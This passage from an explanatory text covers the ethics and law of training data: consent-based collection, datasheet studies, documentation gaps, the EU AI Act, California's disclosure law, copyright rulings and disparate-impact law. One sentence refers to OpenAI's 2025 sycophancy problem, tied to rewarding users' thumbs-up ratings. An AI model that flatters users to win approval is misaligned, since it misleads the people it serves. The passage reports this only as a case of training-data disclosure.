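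The photographs are also less varied than those in datasets scraped from the web. People tend to stand in the middle of the picture, close to the camera, which is probably one reason many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped images. A company that tested only on FHIBE might overestimate how well its model works in everyday use.

FHIBE shows that a company can collect a useful test set with consent, decent pay and the option to withdraw. Sony never tried to train a large model this way, so FHIBE isn't evidence that anyone can.

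### Do datasheets change what engineers notice?

A process can improve a dataset only if the people following it pay attention. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) describes an experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers and students that tested whether datasheets help. Each participant received 171 photographs of faces and a request from an invented chain of jewellery shops for software to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. About 89 per cent of the faces appeared to be white, and 71 per cent of the photographs showed men.

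Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the 23 participants, chosen at random, and asked all of them to think aloud while they planned their work for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, gradually moving the questions towards ethics. The table shows when each person first raised an ethical problem.

| First mention of an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
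| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed problems more often and at an earlier stage of the session. Boyd didn't trust the exact times enough to report them, because some people came to a worry gradually and it was hard to say when they had noticed it.

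The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still give the datasheet group a lead this large about 15 per cent of the time. The study took place in July 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd were in the news, so participants may have been thinking about race and policing.

The participants' comments are more informative than the totals. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, although three complained about its length. The one who didn't open it was the only person in the study who never mentioned a problem. One engineer joked about not caring while skimming the privacy questions, but after reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's effects on the people in it, said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." All four people who considered looking for a different dataset had a datasheet.

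This datasheet was unusually candid in disclosing that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. A datasheet without these disclosures would probably get less of a response from readers. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, though five did so only when Boyd asked directly. A manager who asked a team the same question before it started work might therefore achieve a good deal, with less effort than a datasheet takes.

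Participants who noticed the racial imbalance and wanted to correct it disagreed about whether the photographs should match the shops' customers, match the American population, or be split equally between groups. One planned to darken the skin in existing photographs, but another dropped the same idea because facial features differ too. A written target and a stakeholder map would have helped them choose between these aims, but a datasheet for a finished dataset can't help with that choice.

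### How often anyone documents a dataset

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public collections, in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*. They first published the work in 2023, so it describes practice from a few years ago.

| Information on the dataset's page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already been used for | 95% |
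| Description of the entries | 92% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| Whether people consented (datasets about people only) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Ethics review | 1% |
| Analysis of possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues read only each dataset's download page, so some of the missing information may be in research papers. But many users will see only that page. Reporting also differed sharply between websites. All 25 datasets on OpenML reported on missing values, and none of those on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a site provides a field for the information. Adding a field for uses to avoid might therefore be more effective than appealing again to researchers' consciences.

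Models have similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) checked about 98,000 automatically generated lists of the components behind AI models. Only 39 per cent gave any information about datasets.

Large companies have become more secretive by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But Meta fell by 29 points and Mistral by 37, and some companies withheld facts they had previously published. IBM scored 95, which shows that a developer can disclose far more than most do.

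Two studies from 2021 help explain the neglect. Morgan Scheuerman, who later worked on FHIBE, and two colleagues analysed 114 publications that introduced computer-vision datasets. They concluded that the field values efficiency over care, universal datasets over ones suited to a particular context, an appearance of impartiality over openness about who did the labelling, and work on models over work on data.

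Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues studied the effects of that last preference. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States, and 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade". *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) describes these as model failures that result from earlier, undervalued work on data. In the grant project, a cascade could begin with the question about heating. If the city had skipped the pilot, the mistake would have affected 1,200 interviews, the model and a winter of rankings before anyone asked why people in cold flats kept coming last.

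### Cost, box-ticking and the power to stop

The most common objection is cost. At FHIBE's $10.75 an image, a dataset the size of LAION-5B would cost about $63 billion. GeoDE, a dataset of photographs of objects without identifiable people, cost $1.08 an image, so the total at that price would still exceed $6 billion. Andrews and colleagues accept that their recommendations may not extend to billions of images. They suggest that small teams pool their resources, and that funders move money away from methods that need so much data. With the second suggestion, they are in effect asking developers to build something else. That is defensible, but it doesn't explain how to train a large language model with everyone's consent.

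The objection is weaker for a project like the city's, which needs 1,400 interviews rather than billions of documents. The interviews in the main collection cost as much as 48 grants, and the ranking affects 1,000 grants every year. The money was probably well spent if the model redirects 200 of those grants to needier households, but the city should have kept the points rule if it redirects 20. The city can use the pilot to estimate how many grants the model would redirect before paying for the main collection.

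A second objection is that teams will fill in the documents and change nothing. Gebru and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested their questions at two large technology companies. Product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other stages. They also reworded questions that invited yes-or-no answers. They oppose automating datasheets because creators benefit mainly from having to think about the answers.

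Checks on documentation can encourage box-ticking too. Many of the indicators in *TEDI* (2025) are met if a document mentions something, such as an ethics review, an audit or a process for removing records. A document could satisfy the last of these by describing a process that nobody has built. A reviewer could learn more by submitting a removal request and checking whether the record disappears, or by asking ten participants what they think they agreed to.

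Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. A team that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write as little as possible, and rewording the questions will not change that.

The hardest objection to answer is that documents can't stop a harmful project. One of Boyd's participants said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job," and several wanted an outside body to consult. Under IEEE 7000, the organisation's leaders approve the ranking of values, and they may be the people who most want the system.

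One response is to require documentation before a project can proceed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they add to their registry. That would keep out undocumented data, but it would still admit a harmful dataset with a good description. The review that Andrews and colleagues propose goes further because a conference could reject a dataset before anyone collects it, though a company that doesn't want to publish can ignore the conference.

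The city can give its panel a veto, which the mayor may override only by publishing the reasons. Without a veto, the city could complete all nine steps, learn from the panel that the tool ranks disabled applicants too low, and still launch the tool.

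## What does the law require of those who collect training data?

Unlike the city's panel, a regulator may be able to order an organisation to fix a tool or stop using it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 gives regulators that power over *high-risk* systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and police use to judge people. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so collectors there have to look to copyright cases, state disclosure rules and civil rights law.

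### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires them to manage their design choices, the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The recruiter, for example, would have to state that income is supposed to measure skill.

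Developers must then examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An annex to the Act requires datasheets that describe where the data came from and how people labelled it. Regulators can demand these documents, but developers don't have to publish them, so an applicant the recruiter rejects may never see the assumption about income.

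None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include those for employment, education and credit assessment. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a company could release a hiring model in November 2027 and avoid Article 10 as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

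One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards meant to explain how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, has appeared.

Industry also objects to the cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The 1,200 interviews in the grant example would cost more, but Article 10 doesn't require anyone to measure the target directly. A large vendor could easily afford the estimated cost. It is considerable for a start-up, though the amendments let smaller companies file simpler documentation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that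 the amendments only postponed the problem.

### Would the spending label have breached Article 10?

The Act might not cover the health-spending model even if a developer released it in Europe after the deadline. Stand-alone health systems count as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential services, but a private hospital choosing patients for its own programme could fall outside that category. The software might still qualify as a medical device.

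If the Act did cover the model, the developer could meet the duty to formulate assumptions by writing down the false assumption that next year's spending measures health need. The developer could also argue that the bills were accurate and complete.

The duties on bias would be harder to meet. The developer's records contained diagnoses, so it could have compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. If the developer checked only whether the model predicted costs equally well for both groups, it would have missed a bias likely to affect patients' health. If it found that bias and sold the model unchanged, it would have failed to take appropriate measures.

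The developer might reply that the model was meant to predict cost, for which spending is a perfect label. A company that had advertised the model as a way to choose patients for extra care would struggle with this defence, because under the Act a system's purpose also depends on the provider's instructions and sales material. The developer would therefore probably have breached Article 10, mainly because it failed to test its assumption. This is an interpretation of the text, since no court can apply the article to such a model before the deadline.

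### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare patients by race, the developer would need data that European law normally forbids it to process. The 2026 amendments put the exception to this ban in a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

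Article 4a already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for 2027. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems. It extends to makers and users of other AI systems too, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Europe's data-protection authorities recommended that processing under the article remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text keeps that condition.

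These safeguards protect the people in the data but could weaken the checks. An outside auditor might count as another party, and a developer that has deleted the data can't easily repeat the test a year later.

### Personal data in training sets

The AI Act doesn't replace the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The GDPR requires anyone who trains a model on personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent. Developers of large models usually rely on another basis, "legitimate interests". In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that this basis can cover training if the developer has a lawful interest, needs the data for that interest, and does not override the rights of the people concerned. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training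 on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out.

The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR, including how it treats AI training. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR changes were not yet law and negotiations were continuing when the AI amendments took effect in July 2026.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but regulators can act when a company misleads people about their data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete photographs from deactivated accounts and the face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs. That remedy goes further than the usual one, which is to leave a person's data out of the next model.

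### Disclosure rules for generative models

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a copyright policy. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In its template for the summary, developers list their main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

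The copyright policy must explain how the developer respects owners' opt-outs. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, for example in machine-readable form. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to follow robots.txt.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022 to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources of the data, its size and purpose, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

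*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the bill. Industry groups objected that it was vague, technically demanding and a threat to trade secrets, and legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". They also accepted ranges instead of exact counts and limited the bill to generative AI. It would therefore not cover the recruiter's model or the health-spending model.

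Of the three early summaries that Shen and colleagues examined, Anthropic's is the most detailed. OpenAI's names broad categories, such as public data and information from users. Google's acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so vague summaries could become the industry standard.

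### Trade secrets and the limits of a summary

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company argues its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. California responds that the law requires factual information to help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

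A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. Jones Walker, another law firm, stresses that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remained in force.

The trade-secret objection has some merit. A list of rare sources could save a rival months of searching, and a developer that paid to find them would lose part of its advantage. The objection is weaker when the required summary contains little more than "public internet data". Popular AI reports that California accuses xAI of failing to identify any specific secret it would have to reveal.

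The opposite criticism is that such a summary is too coarse to be useful. Shen and colleagues match several aims of disclosure with the information each would need:

| Aim | What someone would need |
|---|---|
| Learn whether a dataset contains personal information | A statement from the developer |
| Find out whether a model trained on a particular book | A way to look up that book |
| Judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or all the data |

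California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish only a summary of their training data, which is unlikely to reveal a wrong target. Before the 2025 sycophancy problem, for example, OpenAI made users' thumbs-up ratings part of a model's reward. It could truthfully report that it trains on information from users without revealing this. A developer can also say that it filtered web pages for quality without saying how much of a dialect the filter removed. To find such faults, an outsider would need to know how the label or filter was defined and how it performed in tests against a better measure.

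Enforcement is also weak in California. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. European fines for general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest summary may expose a Californian developer to a copyright or privacy suit, so disclosing too little can be safer.

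### What the copyright rulings decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much someone copied, and the effect on the work's market. Five rulings from 2025 show how much the outcome depends on the facts and the country.

| Case | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
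| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US, February) | Copying legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use | Generative AI |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US, June) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Models that reproduce books in their answers |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US, June) | Training on 13 authors' books was fair use on the evidence they presented | Whether authors could win by proving that AI text floods their market |
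| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK, November) | An image generator that stores no copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy | Training in the UK, because Getty dropped that claim |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany, November) | A model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them | Training that leaves no recoverable text |

The judges in the two June rulings disagreed about market harm, though they sit in the same federal district and ruled two days apart. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write would produce more competing books. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison in the Meta case, because one company can use a model to produce far more text than any class of schoolchildren could. All three American decisions came from trial courts, so they don't bind other judges.

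Differences in the evidence help reconcile the German and British rulings. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, while the London court accepted that the image model did not store the pictures. A developer that prevents its model from reproducing text word for word therefore reduces its legal risk and protects authors.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it does not license future training or set a price for it. Later that year, Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno. These deals included licences for new products.

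The clearest lesson for collectors is to get copies lawfully. These cases don't protect people who appear in a text but don't own it. A dataset can also comply fully with copyright law and still have labels that measure the wrong thing.

### When a neutral label has unequal effects

Anti-discrimination law comes closer to addressing the problem of a wrong target. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned an American company that required a high-school diploma and satisfactory scores on two tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal even if the company did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call such an unjustified effect *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote the rule against it in employment into statute in 1991.

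It has three stages, which would apply to the recruiter as follows:

1. The rejected applicants show that the practice has unequal effects. The model selects 50 per cent of group A and 21 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.42. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Predicting income accurately isn't enough, because the employer has to connect income with performance at work.
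3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the business with less unequal effects and that the employer refuses to adopt. A day's trial work might qualify.

Experiments like the one with three health labels are valuable evidence at the third stage because they can reveal such an alternative. The second stage is a weaker safeguard. Barocas and Selbst warned in their essay on employment law that a court may accept a model simply because it predicts a job-related outcome well, even if the records of that outcome reflect past prejudice.

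In the US, patients have less protection than job applicants. Federal law forbids hospitals that receive federal money to discriminate by race, but under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals can't use the main statute to sue over unequal effects alone and depend on federal agencies to act. The EU's rule against *indirect discrimination* is broader. It covers race in health care and social protection as well as employment, and anyone who uses a neutral practice with unequal effects must justify it.

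### The federal retreat and the states

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority and to review the rules behind it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its regulations on unequal effects in federally funded programmes.

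The order's supporters argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance groups by race to avoid lawsuits. That concern is fair if an employer responds to a gap in selection rates by setting quotas, but weaker if the employer finds a better measure of job performance, which lets it judge each applicant more accurately.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let plaintiffs proceed with a nationwide collective action claiming that Workday's applicant-screening software disadvantages people aged 40 and over. An earlier ruling in the case allowed them to sue Workday as well as the employers that use its software, so vendors have a reason to check their labels.

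Several states have gone further. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. New Jersey's detailed disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, also cover automated tools.

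State enforcement has also covered the choice of label. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The allegations included that Earnest had trained a model on its staff's past discretionary decisions, and that it had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college as a feature.
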